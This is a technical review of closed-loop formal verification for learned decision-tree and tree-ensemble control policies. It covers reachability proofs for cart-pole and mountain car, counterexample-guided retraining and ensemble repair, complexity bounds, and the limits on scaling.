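No one appears to have published a closed-loop proof for a learned decision tree that drives a car. The nearest results are for hand-written rules. *Verse* (Li, Braught and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that verifies cars and drones whose decisions follow if-then rules written in Python. Under a typical rule, a car changes lane when another vehicle is close ahead. A separate controller steers the car along the chosen lane, and the tool computes reachable sets for all the vehicles together.

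One of their experiments shows what the closed loop adds. Three cars share a road, and only one of them reacts to the others. On straight lanes, the tool proved that the cars always stay at least 1 metre apart. On curved lanes, it found a possible violation after the reacting car moves to the left. The decision rule was the same on both roads, so checking the rule alone could not have revealed any difference. (The violation may be spurious.)

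In another experiment, cars drive in a line, and each brakes when a vehicle ahead is within 18 metres. The smallest real gap between two cars is about 12 metres. Verse guaranteed a gap of 11.1 metres for two cars but only 4.3 metres for four, because the uncertainty about when each car brakes carries over to the car behind it. JuliaReach, the general tool on which Schilling and colleagues built their verifier, guaranteed about 11.9 metres in every case but took 21 to 42 times as long.

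Verse could accept a decision tree, which is also a set of if-then rules, but it would be poorly suited to a tree that chooses a new action many times per second. Li and colleagues tested a controller that acts 100 times per second and can apply force only in fixed steps, much like a tree with constant leaves. After one second, the computed set was 3.5 times as large as the starting set when they treated the controller as part of the continuous motion, and 128 times as large when they treated every reading as a possible change of mode. The engine they used in most experiments also fits its error bounds to simulated runs, so its guarantees depend on how well those bounds cover runs it did not simulate, a weakness that Taylor models do not have.

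Closed-loop results also exist for learned policies that control several moving agents, but these policies are neural networks. *Collision Avoidance Verification of Multiagent Systems with Learned Policies* (2024) works backwards from a collision between two agents. It computes a set containing every relative position from which their networks could bring them too close in the next step. This set included unsafe cases that two million random simulations had missed. As the agents move, a program can compare their estimated positions with the set and warn of a possible collision.

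For aircraft, the standard test case is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, along with simplified versions that give only horizontal or only vertical instructions. The published proofs appear to cover neural networks and lookup tables, but no learned decision trees. In the best-known result, cited by Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani, Katz and colleagues used Reluplex to verify safety properties of a prototype network with 300 neurons in six layers. Bastani and colleagues later applied the same tool to Atari Pong. Reluplex analyses the network without a model of the aircraft's flight, so these properties also concern single decisions.

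## What a failed proof returns, and retraining from it

A verifier that cannot prove a tree safe usually returns the states where the proof failed, and researchers can use them to repair the tree. Bastani and colleagues did this by hand when Z3 found a starting state from which their toy Pong player lost. Two newer methods automate the repair. VESPA retrains a single tree from the states where verification failed, and a debugging loop for tree ensembles changes the scores stored in their leaves.

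### Proof, violation or undecided

Suppose a verifier has computed a set that contains every state a cart-pole can be in at step 60. If the whole set is within the angle limit, the pole is provably safe at that step. If the whole set is outside the limit, the pole has fallen, because the set contains at least one state the cart-pole can reach. If the set is only partly within the limit, the result is undecided, because the cart-pole may never reach the states outside it. The result is also undecided if the verifier runs out of time or memory.

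*A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) describes the same problem for neural networks, where computed bounds can be too loose to prove or refute a property. With decision trees, when a threshold cuts a set, one of the pieces may also contain no states that a real run can reach. In the mountain-car example, the part of the box to the left of x = −0.47 includes speeds below 0.000604, which no real car has at those positions. A leaf for x ≤ −0.47 and v ≤ 0.0006 would therefore receive a piece of the box that no real car can be in. Even if this whole piece later entered an unsafe region, no real run would have failed.

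An "unsafe" verdict from VESPA can be a real violation or a false alarm, and simulation can often show which. Researchers pick random states from the part of the starting set that led to the suspect box and run the policy from each one. One failing run confirms the violation. If no run fails, the result is still undecided, because the samples may have missed the failing states.

This works well for mountain car, where only the starting position varies. With 1,024 simulated runs per starting interval, König and colleagues confirmed nearly all the failures. In cart-pole, four starting variables vary, and failing starts can be much harder to find. One VIPER tree fails from about 12 in 100 million starting states. If these states formed a single four-dimensional cube, each side would be less than 2% of the starting range's length.

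Splitting the suspect region into smaller parts also helps, but Marzari and colleagues warn that the number of parts can grow exponentially in the worst case. An under-approximation, which contains only states that real runs reach, would confirm violations without sampling. Schilling and colleagues mention this as future work.

### High reward and proved safety

The cart-pole reward seems to measure safety directly, because the policy receives one point per step until the pole falls or the cart leaves the track, up to 500 points. A policy that always scores 500 is safe for 500 steps, so one that averages close to 500 might be expected to pass verification for 200 steps.

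None of the six policies that König and colleagues selected for average rewards of at least 490 did so, although all six passed for ten steps. They chose three from 21 VIPER trees, with leaf limits from 2 to 128, and three from 32 SYMPOL policies. The verifier proved one of the six safe for only 27 steps, and policies with higher average rewards were not always verified for more steps.

A controller can have a high average score and still fail on rare occasions. A run that fails before step 200 loses at least 300 points, but a controller can still average 490 if one run in 30 fails that early. The 12 failing starts in 100 million lower that tree's average by at most 0.00006 points.

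König and colleagues simulated runs from 100 million random starts to look for real failures. They found failures within 200 steps for 20 of the 21 VIPER trees, including two of the three with high rewards. The exception is apparently the third high-reward tree, which has depth 9. Because 100 million samples produced no failures for this tree, its share of failing starts is probably below 3 in 100 million, but it may not be zero. They also report no failing runs for the three selected SYMPOL policies, so these may be safe for 200 steps even though the verifier could not prove it.

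### From a violating box to a training start

VESPA uses the boxes that caused an "unsafe" verdict to decide where training runs should start. Each round has four steps:

- Verify the tree and collect every box that extends outside the safe set at the first violating step.
- Trace the unsafe part of each box back through the actions that led to it.
- Retrain the tree, starting half of the training runs in the regions found this way.
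- Verify the new tree, and keep it only if the proof reaches at least as far as before.

To trace a box back, VESPA solves the equations of motion for the earlier state, once per recorded action, starting with the latest. In the linearised cart-pole model, a state (θ′, ω′) that followed a push u came from

ω = (ω′ − 0.3155 θ′ + 0.2927 u) / 0.9937

θ = θ′ − 0.02 ω.

For example, suppose the pole has just passed the limit with θ′ = 0.21 and ω′ = 0.5, after a push to the right. One step earlier, it was leaning by about 0.195 and swinging right at about 0.73. The push to the right was the correct action, but it came too late.

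Training from that earlier state would be useless. In the standard cart-pole code, the next angle depends only on the current angle and angular velocity, so an action cannot affect the angle until two steps later. The same is true of the cart's position. VESPA must therefore go back at least two steps, and usually more, to reach a state where a different action could help. König and colleagues tried 2, 6, 10 and 14 steps and chose 10 (0.2 seconds).

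For mountain car, tracing a failure back to its cause means going back all 200 steps, because the verifier detects a failure only when the time limit expires before the car reaches the goal, and the cause may be an action at the very beginning. The resulting regions are therefore the starting positions for which the proof still fails.

With B regions, VESPA starts each training run in any given region with probability

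0.5 / B,

however small the region is. The other half of the runs start in the usual range, so that the tree does not forget how to handle ordinary starts. Each round has 100,000 simulated steps, enough for 500 full-length runs. If failing starts were as rare as 12 in 100 million, 500 ordinary runs would have only about one chance in 17,000 of including one.

Training uses PPO, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm that König and colleagues had also used to train the original trees. A run that starts partway through the 200 steps lasts only for the remaining steps. In cart-pole, the first unsafe state ends the run with a penalty of 100 points.

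Some traced regions may contain states that real runs never reach, because the original violation may have been spurious and tracing back adds further approximation. Training on these states can waste time but cannot invalidate the proof, because the verifier checks every new tree from the full starting set.

### Results with and without counterexamples

The loop's last step discards any tree with a shorter proof, so the verified horizon can never fall, and repeated attempts alone might increase it. König and colleagues therefore compared VESPA with an otherwise identical loop in which every training run starts in the usual range. The table shows both loops after different numbers of retraining rounds. The cart-pole columns give the mean number of verified steps over 48 runs of each loop, and the mountain-car columns give how many of 60 runs ended in a full proof.

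| Rounds | Cart-pole, with counterexamples | Cart-pole, without | Mountain car, with counterexamples | Mountain car, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 63.8 | 63.8 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | at least 79.0 | at least 70.7 | 20 | 13 |
| 2 | at least 85.1 | at least 74.5 | 36 | 23 |
| 3 | at least 86.2 | at least 76.9 | 45 | 32 |
| 5 | at least 90.4 | at least 79.8 | 53 | 46 |
| 11 | at least 92.7 | at least 85.2 | – | – |

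On cart-pole, the loop without counterexamples needed ten rounds to match VESPA's result after two. But by the end it had achieved about three quarters of VESPA's measured gain, so retraining and keeping the best tree accounted for much of the improvement. Neither loop produced a tree that the verifier could prove safe for 200 steps.

Most of the final cart-pole figures are lower bounds because the verifier ran out of memory before finding a violation. Memory ran out in 40 of the 48 runs with counterexamples and 26 of the 48 without. If it runs out after step 95, the tree is provably safe up to that step but may be safe for all 200. A violation that the verifier finds may also be spurious, in which case the tree is safe for longer than the figure indicates.

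The difference between 92.7 and 85.2 therefore does not reliably measure VESPA's advantage. Comparing pairs of runs that began with the same tree and random seed is more informative. After three rounds, VESPA had the longer proof in 26 pairs and the shorter one in 5. The other 17 were equal or impossible to rank. By the end, VESPA was ahead in 14 pairs and behind in 2. Fewer pairs could be ranked because more of them consisted of two lower bounds.

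The averages are also affected by König and colleagues' exclusion of 13 trained trees, on which the verifier ran out of memory before it found any violation. These trees may have been some of the safest. The 48 runs are also not independent, because they come from 12 trained trees, each used both pruned and unpruned.

Longer cart-pole proofs came with lower rewards. The mean fell from 496 to 423 points with counterexamples and to 477 without. The medians were 492 and 500, so most of the retrained trees still scored almost perfectly, while a minority became much worse. König and colleagues suggest that rewards fell because training runs end by step 200, while the reward counts 500 steps. A tree could let the cart drift off the track at step 300 without any penalty in training. But runs in the loop without counterexamples also end at step 200, so this does not fully explain why VESPA's trees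 lost more. Runs that start partway through are even shorter, which may have added to the effect.

In the mountain car task, the verifier could prove before retraining that the car reaches the goal from 55.7% of the starting range on average. In 53 of the 60 runs, at most five rounds of VESPA produced a tree that provably brings the car to the goal within 200 steps from every standard starting position. Retraining without counterexamples did so in 46 runs. Where both methods succeeded from the same tree and seed, VESPA needed 2.2 rounds on average, compared with 2.7 without counterexamples. The mean reward rose from 84 to 92 with either method.

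Counterexamples probably mattered little in the first round because almost half of the starting range lacked a proof, so ordinary training runs often started there. After that round, the proven share was 87.2% with counterexamples and 85.9% without. The remaining failures were rarer, and starting training runs at counterexamples helped more. The evidence for this advantage is limited because the 60 runs come from only six trained trees.

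### Repairing an ensemble without retraining

In 2025, Cascioli and colleagues developed a debugging loop for tree ensembles trained to imitate neural networks on planning tasks. The loop searches for unsafe runs, identifies the decisions that caused them, changes those decisions and searches again. When it finds no new faults, it runs a verifier to try to prove the policy safe, by default using the predicate-abstraction method of Jain and colleagues. If the verifier finds an unsafe run, the loop continues from that run.

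The search for faults comes from *Policy Safety Testing in Non-Deterministic Planning* (Jain, Sherbakov and colleagues, 2025). A fault is a decision that can take the system from a state where some policy could still guarantee safety to one where no policy can. When an action has several possible outcomes, the search favours those that bring the system closer to an unsafe state, which finds many more unsafe runs than choosing outcomes uniformly at random. The analysis then works backwards along each unsafe run to find the faults.

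If a car needs 6.25 metres to stop, the fault is the decision that brings it within 6.25 metres of a wall. VESPA traces every cart-pole violation back ten steps, without checking whether the tree could still have prevented it. Finding the exact fault takes more computation, because the analysis has to cover what every other policy could do. This analysis ran out of memory on one of the 21 tasks in the main comparison.

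A mixed-integer program repairs a fault by minimizing the total change to the leaf scores needed to make the policy choose a different action in that state. In the earlier example of a three-tree ensemble, the two actions scored 12 and 14, and the first tree contributed 6 of the 12 points. If the second action is a fault, the program could raise the 6 to 8.1, which would make the totals 14.1 and 14, so the policy would choose the first action. Other states that reach the changed leaf also get a higher score for the first action, so the repair can correct similar faults that the search has not found. It could also change correct decisions, which is why the program keeps the changes small.

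No new scores can work if two faulty states need different actions but reach the same leaves, because the policy must choose the same action in both. The method then adds a tree that separates the two states. This was necessary only in Beluga, where the policy for five parts grew from 20 trees to 39.

Cascioli and colleagues measured how far repairs carry over to other states by comparing them with "penalty trees", each of which forbids one action in one exact state. They applied both methods to the same faults and, where a task had enough starting states, tested the policies on 10,000 that the loop had not used. The table shows six of the tasks.

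| Task | Unsafe starts before | After changing scores | After penalty trees | Runs reaching the goal, before | After changing scores | Proved safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beluga, 5 parts | 100% | 0% | 100% | 69.4% | 100% | yes |
| Truck on a one-way line, large | 100% | 1.2% | 95.3% | 0% | 98.8% | no |
| Truck on an icy two-way line, small | 100% | 0% | 99.2% | 17.2% | 13.8% | yes |
| Car following another car | 22.4% | 0% | 22.4% | 77.6% | 100% | no |
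| Blocksworld, 8 blocks, with costs | 1.3% | 0% | 0.9% | 91.8% | 37.3% | no |
| Transport | 2.3% | 0% | 2.3% | 0% | 0% | no |

Penalty trees often made almost no difference, so most of the improvement from changing scores came from states outside the list of known faults. Cascioli and colleagues conclude that the repairs did not make policies worse at reaching their goals, except in Blocksworld, where the repaired policies kept returning to the same states. The truck on the icy two-way line also reached its goal slightly less often. The Transport policy became safer but never reached its goal, before or after the repair.

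The verifier helped find faults as well as produce the final proof. On the icy two-way line, the policy was still unsafe from 29.3% of starts when the loop ran without verification, and from none when it ran with verification. In most other tasks, the search alone found enough faults to bring the figure to zero.

This kind of repair guarantees that the policy no longer makes the known faulty decisions, while retraining in VESPA does not guarantee that any particular counterexample disappears. The repair's new action may also be faulty, but the loop can find and repair it in a later round. Cascioli and colleagues prove that the loop always ends with a safe policy if the task has finitely many states, a safe policy exists, and time and memory are unlimited. In the final tests, 14 of the 19 repaired policies had no unsafe starts, but only six of these had a proof of safety.

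## How cost grows with tree size, dimension and horizon

Most of VESPA's cart-pole runs ended because the verifier ran out of memory, and most attempts to verify repaired ensembles ran out of time or memory. Better software can avoid only part of this cost, because the problem is hard even for very simple systems. Schilling and colleagues proved this for systems in which an action just adds a constant to the state:

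sₖ₊₁ = sₖ + u.

For these systems, the reach-avoid problem is PSPACE-complete if the number of steps is bounded and undecidable if it is not. PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest problems that a computer can solve using memory that grows polynomially with input size, with no limit on time. Both proofs construct a tree that makes the system imitate a computer.

### A tree that runs a tape machine

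The bounded-time proof uses a linear bounded automaton, a simple model of a computer with a finite number of internal states, a tape that holds one symbol per cell, and a head that reads one cell at a time. In each step, the internal state and the symbol under the head determine the symbol to write, the next internal state and the direction to move. The head cannot leave the part of the tape that holds the input, which is n symbols with a marker at each end. Deciding whether such a machine accepts its input is a standard PSPACE-complete problem.

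Schilling and colleagues describe the machine with n + 4 numbers: one for the symbol in each of the n + 2 cells, one for the internal state and one for the head's position. The tree tests the internal state, then the head's position, then the symbol in that cell, so the leaf it reaches corresponds to exactly one rule. The leaf's action adds the amounts required by that rule to the state, position and symbol numbers, so each control step carries out one step of the machine.

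In their example, the machine has three internal states (0 is the start, 1 is failure and 2 is acceptance) and four symbols (0, 1, and the numbers 2 and 3 for the left and right markers). If it reads a 1 in state 0, it writes a 0, moves right and accepts. For the input "1", the system starts with the three cells, the internal state and the position at

(2, 1, 3, 0, 1).

The tree reaches the leaf for state 0, position 1 and symbol 1, which stores the action (0, −1, 0, 2, 1). The next state is (2, 0, 3, 2, 2). Its internal state is 2, so the system has reached its goal.

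The tree needs a leaf for every combination of internal state, position and symbol, which makes 3 × 3 × 4 = 36 leaves here. It repeats the position tests under every internal state and the symbol tests under every position, so its size is proportional to the product |Q| · |A| · (n + 2), where |Q| is the number of internal states and |A| the number of symbols. The proof incorrectly gives the size as the sum |Q| + |A| + n, but the theorem still holds because the product is also polynomial.

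The proof also needs a limit on the number of steps. The machine has only

|Q| · |A|ⁿ⁺² · (n + 2)

different configurations, and if it runs for longer than that, it must have repeated one and will loop forever. In the example, this limit is 576 steps. For an input of 100 symbols, it is about 8 × 10⁶³, but writing down this number takes only 64 digits, so the description of the problem stays short.

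The hardness result therefore relies on enormous horizons. If a discrete-time system runs for 200 steps, any violation has a short certificate, which is the list of the 200 leaves that the run visits. Given this list, a linear program can quickly check whether some starting state produces a run that visits those leaves in order. Finding the list may still take exponential time, but most computer scientists believe that problems with such certificates are easier than PSPACE-complete ones.

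### Three variables are enough

Without a time limit, even a system with three state variables can be undecidable. Schilling and colleagues show this by imitating a two-counter machine, which runs a numbered list of instructions. An instruction can add one to a counter, subtract one from it unless it is zero, jump to another instruction if a counter is zero, or stop. Given a suitable program, such a machine can carry out any computation.

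Two of the state variables, x₁ and x₂, are the counters, and the third, p, is the number of the current instruction. Take the following program:

1. Add 1 to the first counter.
2. If the second counter is zero, go to instruction 1.
3. Stop.

The corresponding tree has four leaves:

p ≤ 1 ⇒ u = (1, 0, 1)

1 < p ≤ 2 and x₂ ≤ 0 ⇒ u = (0, 0, −1)

1 < p ≤ 2 and x₂ > 0 ⇒ u = (0, 0, 1)

p > 2 ⇒ u = (0, 0, −3).

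The goal is p = 0, which the system can reach only through the "stop" leaf. From (0, 0, 1), the system moves to (1, 0, 2), (1, 0, 1), (2, 0, 2) and so on, never reaching the goal. A program with n instructions needs at most 2n leaves. No algorithm can decide every reach-avoid question of this kind, because it could then also decide whether any given program stops, which is impossible.

The second counter in this program is always zero, so "x₂ = 0 and p is 1 or 2" is an inductive invariant that proves the goal unreachable. Set propagation would not prove this, because x₁ keeps growing and the reachable sets never stop changing. Undecidability means every sound method must fail on some systems, although different methods can fail on different ones.

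The construction needs counters that can grow without limit. If the state has to stay in a bounded region, it can reach only finitely many values from a given start by adding fixed rational amounts, so a search would eventually finish.

### Up to ℓᵏ sets

To answer a yes-or-no question in bounded time, a program can follow one run at a time and store only the current state and a step counter. Schilling and colleagues' algorithm computes the whole reachable set, so it has to keep every piece. Let ℓ be the number of leaves and Nₖ the number of sets after k steps. The tree cuts each set into at most ℓ pieces, and the dynamics turn each piece into one new set. Therefore

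Nₖ₊₁ ≤ ℓ · Nₖ, with N₀ = 1, which gives Nₖ ≤ ℓᵏ.

For the five-node cart-pole tree and 25 control periods, this bound is 3²⁵, or about 850 billion. For a tree with 128 leaves and 200 steps, it is about 10⁴²¹. The bound is doubly exponential in the number of digits needed to write k, because k grows exponentially with that number. Schilling and colleagues conjecture that no algorithm for computing the full reachable set can do better in the worst case.

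A one-variable system can reach the bound. Suppose the dynamics are sₖ₊₁ = 2sₖ + u, and the tree outputs 0 if s ≤ 0.5 and −1 otherwise. If s starts anywhere between 0 and 1, the tree cuts this interval in half, and the dynamics stretch each half back to the full interval. After k steps there are 2ᵏ sets, all practically identical. A verifier that deletes sets contained in others would need to keep only one. VESPA would keep two, because it compares only sets that result from the same action.

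### Cost follows the cuts

In practice, the number of sets depends mainly on how often a set straddles a threshold between different actions. In the five-node tree, for example, a set with ω below −0.201 can cross the threshold at θ = −0.014 without a cut, because the action is "left" on both sides. Some leaves may also lie in parts of the state space that the system never visits. Schilling and colleagues therefore consider tree size a poor measure of difficulty.

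The number of sets depends heavily on how often they are cut. If it doubles every ten steps, one set becomes about a million after 200 steps, and if it doubles every five, one set becomes about a trillion. If no set ever straddles a threshold between different actions, there is still only one set, even if the tree has thousands of leaves.

Over-approximation also makes cuts more frequent, because a wider box is more likely to straddle a threshold. The verifier then has to propagate the extra pieces, which can straddle further thresholds.

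A larger tree usually has more thresholds in the region where the system operates, so tree size still has some effect. VESPA may be more sensitive to tree size than Schilling and colleagues' algorithm, because VESPA also splits boxes at the boundaries between leaves that store the same action.

Schilling and colleagues base their view on experience and do not report how often their sets were cut, but their run times are consistent with it. The quadrotor tree has 35 times as many nodes as the cart-pole tree, but verifying it took only about five times as long per control period (2.8 seconds against 0.6). Verifying the mountain-car tree, which is almost twice as large as the cart-pole tree, took about 0.05 seconds per step. This comparison is rough because the systems also differ in dynamics and number of variables.

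Schubert and Höller verified two boosted tree-ensemble policies for Blocksworld with six blocks, each with 20 trees and a depth limit of 8. Both searches took 80 steps. With their incremental method, verification took 8 seconds for the policy that ignores action costs and 138 seconds for the one that also receives the cost variables. The number of trees, depth limit and horizon were the same in both cases, so the additional variables are the likely cause of the difference.

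### The proofs side by side

The table lists the closed-loop proofs described so far. The number in brackets counts the state variables that vary at the start. Times given as a range cover several policies, and the times for VESPA are medians per verification.

| System and source | State variables | Tree size | Horizon | Model | Method | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toy Pong, Bastani and colleagues | 5 (5) | 31 nodes | all time | piecewise linear, exact | SMT | under 5 s |
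| Cart-pole, angle, Bastani and colleagues | 4 (4) | 3 nodes | 10 steps | linearised | SMT | 1.5 s |
| Cart-pole, convergence, Bastani and colleagues | 4 (4) | 3 nodes, linear leaves | all time | polynomial approximation | Lyapunov function | 3.9 s |
| Cart-pole, angle, Vasic and colleagues | 4 (4) | 2–8 trees with a gate | 10 steps | linearised | SMT | 5.5–336 s |
| Cart-pole, angle, Schilling and colleagues | 4 (4) | 5 nodes | all time | nonlinear, continuous | Taylor models | 15 s |
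| Quadrotor, Schilling and colleagues | 6 (2) | 177 nodes | 30 periods | continuous | Taylor models | 84 s |
| Acrobot, Schilling and colleagues | 4 (2) | 7 and 9 nodes | up to 500 periods | nonlinear, continuous | Taylor models | 101 and 113 s |
| Mountain car, Schilling and colleagues | 2 (1) | 9 nodes | 132 steps | nonlinear, discrete | Taylor models | 7 s |
| Mountain car, König and colleagues | 2 (1) | depth 7 | 200 steps | nonlinear, discrete | zonotopes | 23 s |
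| Cart-pole, angle and track, König and colleagues | 4 (4) | depth 7 | mean of at least 92.7 steps | nonlinear, discrete | boxes | 180 s |
| Turtlebot, Jain and colleagues | sensor readings | ensembles | all time | over-approximated | predicate abstraction | under 12 hours |
| Blocksworld, Schubert and Höller | whole numbers | 5–30 trees | all time | exact | decision diagrams | 1 s to 72 min |
| Transport, Schubert and Höller | whole numbers | 5–20 trees | all time | exact | decision diagrams | 2 s to 58 min |
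| Beluga, Schubert and Höller | whole numbers | 5–30 trees | all time | exact | decision diagrams | under 1 s to 4 s |
| Six repaired ensembles, Cascioli and colleagues | varies by task | 20 or more trees | all time | exact | predicate abstraction or IC3 | under 12 hours |

The times are not directly comparable, because Schilling and colleagues used a laptop and König and colleagues used powerful graphics processors. The table leaves out Chang and colleagues' runs, which were meant to compare solvers, and Sadraddini and colleagues' pendulum, for which the result is a map of safe and unsafe starting states.

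The quadrotor has the most state variables of any system with equations of motion. But its proof, like the acrobot's, covers only a small part of the state space, so the sets stay small and are rarely cut.

The computation required can grow exponentially with the number of variables when all of them vary. If a proof succeeds only with boxes one twentieth as wide as each variable's relevant range, covering the full range takes 400 boxes for two variables, 160,000 for four and 64 million for six. Taylor models grow more slowly, since a polynomial of degree 4 has up to 70 coefficients in four variables, 210 in six and 5,985 in 17. But Schilling and colleagues' method replaces a Taylor model with boxes once a threshold cuts it.

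A longer horizon adds little computation once a verifier has found an inductive invariant. Every all-time proof in the table uses such an invariant except the convergence proof, which uses a Lyapunov function instead.

### Balancing for ever and running out of memory

Two rows of the table appear to contradict each other. A 15-second computation on a laptop proved that the five-node tree keeps the pole up forever. VESPA's verifier, running on a much faster machine, could not prove that any of its cart-pole trees was safe for 200 steps.

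The two proofs concern different problems. The proof for the five-node tree limits only the pole's angle and needs a fixed point in only two variables, θ and ω. König and colleagues also require the cart to stay on its track, and their trees have up to 128 leaves and can test all four variables. Even without the track limits, their problem would not reduce to two dimensions, because a tree that tests the cart's position makes the pole's motion depend on that position.

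VESPA also compares sets only within the same step, so it has to work through all 200 steps even if the sets stop changing earlier.

A short calculation suggests how much the two-variable structure helps. In the linearised standard model, the equations for the cart and the pole combine to give

d(v + ⅔ω)/dt = 9.8 θ.

The pushes cancel out of this equation. If θ always stays between −0.06 and 0.06, the quantity v + ⅔ω changes by at most 0.59 per second. In the standard starting range, it is at most 0.083. Integrating once more gives a bound on the cart's position after t seconds:

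|p(t)| ≤ 0.12 + 0.083 t + 0.294 t².

This is less than 2.4 until about t = 2.6, so the cart stays on the track for about 130 control periods. That is longer than VESPA's mean, but the calculation is for a different tree and is not a proof. It ignores the nonlinear terms and assumes the bound of 0.06, which Schilling and colleagues may have proved for a slightly different pole. It also cannot be extended to all time, because the five-node tree does nothing to keep the cart near the centre. A tree that keeps the cart there has to use its position or velocity, and the problem then has four variables again.

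### What might extend the range

Splitting the starting set makes each box smaller and reduces peak memory, because the verifier can process the boxes one after another. König and colleagues used 16,384 boxes for mountain car, where only the position varies. Splitting each of the four cart-pole variables as finely would produce about 7 × 10¹⁶ boxes. A coarser division is more realistic, since halving every variable once gives 16 boxes and halving them again gives 256. König and colleagues used a single starting box in their main cart-pole experiments, although their test with 16 smaller boxes often extended the proof.

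Schilling and colleagues mention that analysing only the boundary of the starting set is sometimes enough. If each variable's range is divided into 100 parts, a four-dimensional box has 100 million cells, but its eight faces have only 8 million. This approach requires neighbouring states to stay together, so that the boundary continues to enclose all the other states. The argument fails if a threshold sends neighbouring states in different directions.

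Some set representations can describe all the pieces created by cuts as a single set. Bird, Pangborn and colleagues (2021) showed in *Hybrid zonotopes* that, for discrete-time systems with linear dynamics in each mode, the description of the reachable set grows only linearly with the number of steps, while the number of ordinary sets it represents can grow exponentially. With one two-valued factor per leaf and step, the five-node tree would need 75 factors for 25 steps, instead of up to 850 billion separate sets.

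The remaining computation is in checking the result, where a solver may have to search through the combinations of factors. Two results from Bird and colleagues could reduce this work. Letting the two-valued factors take any value between −1 and 1 makes the set larger but much easier to check. If this larger set avoids the unsafe region, so does the original set, and no search is necessary. Many combinations of factors also represent empty sets, and Bird and colleagues use binary trees to track the nonempty ones and remove redundant factors.

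Verifying a cart-pole controller requires sets that can also handle nonlinear dynamics. *Hybrid Polynomial Zonotopes* (2025) combines two-valued factors with polynomials and gives a formula for cutting such a set along a flat boundary. No one appears to have tested these sets on a learned decision tree.

Smaller trees lower the worst-case bound, sometimes with little loss in performance. In Bastani and colleagues' experiments with Atari Pong, VIPER needed 769 nodes to reach the maximum score of 21 but only 127 to reach 20. The smaller tree has 64 leaves instead of 385, which reduces the number of possible leaf sequences over ten steps by a factor of about 60 million. Small trees can still be unsafe. König and colleagues found failing runs for two high-reward VIPER trees, one of which has a depth of only 3.

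Slanted thresholds can make trees smaller without changing their behaviour. Vasic and colleagues give the example of a square grid in which the best policy is to go left below the diagonal and right above it. An ordinary tree needs 9 nodes for a 5 × 5 grid and 21 for a 10 × 10 grid, but a single slanted test with two leaves is enough for a grid of any size. When Chang and colleagues obtain slanted trees from neural networks, the size of the trees grows only polynomially with the width of the network's widest hidden layer.

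SMT and MILP solvers can use slanted tests directly, but box-based verifiers can't represent the resulting cuts exactly. If a diagonal threshold cuts a square into two triangles, the smallest box around each triangle is the whole square. The verifier then has two sets, each as large as the original, and has gained no precision. Hybrid zonotopes would avoid this problem because they allow exact cuts in any direction.

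### Half-cheetah and higher dimensions

In 2018, Bastani and colleagues also trained a tree for half-cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner and a standard test for robot control, but they did not verify it. The standard version of the task gives the controller 17 measurements and requires six joint torques as output. The tree has 9,757 nodes and scored 4,014, compared with 4,189 for the neural network it imitated.

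The tree has 4,879 leaves, so two steps allow almost 24 million leaf sequences. A MILP for ten steps would need about 49,000 binary variables for the tree alone. Halving the range of each of the 17 measurements once would produce 131,072 boxes. A proof would also have to model the runner's feet repeatedly hitting and leaving the ground.

No one appears to have published a closed-loop proof for a single learned decision tree with more than six continuous state variables. Jain and colleagues' Turtlebot ensembles may have more if every sensor reading counts as a variable, although their model only loosely describes how these readings change.

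High-dimensional neural-network policies raise similar difficulties. Marzari and colleagues describe the trade-off between precision and scale as especially severe for these policies and discuss probabilistic verification as a response. One such method, PT-LiRPA, bounds the probability that a policy chooses an unsafe action within a given region of states. It scales to larger policies but gives up certainty. It also covers only single decisions, so even a very low probability would not show that a runner stays upright over many steps.
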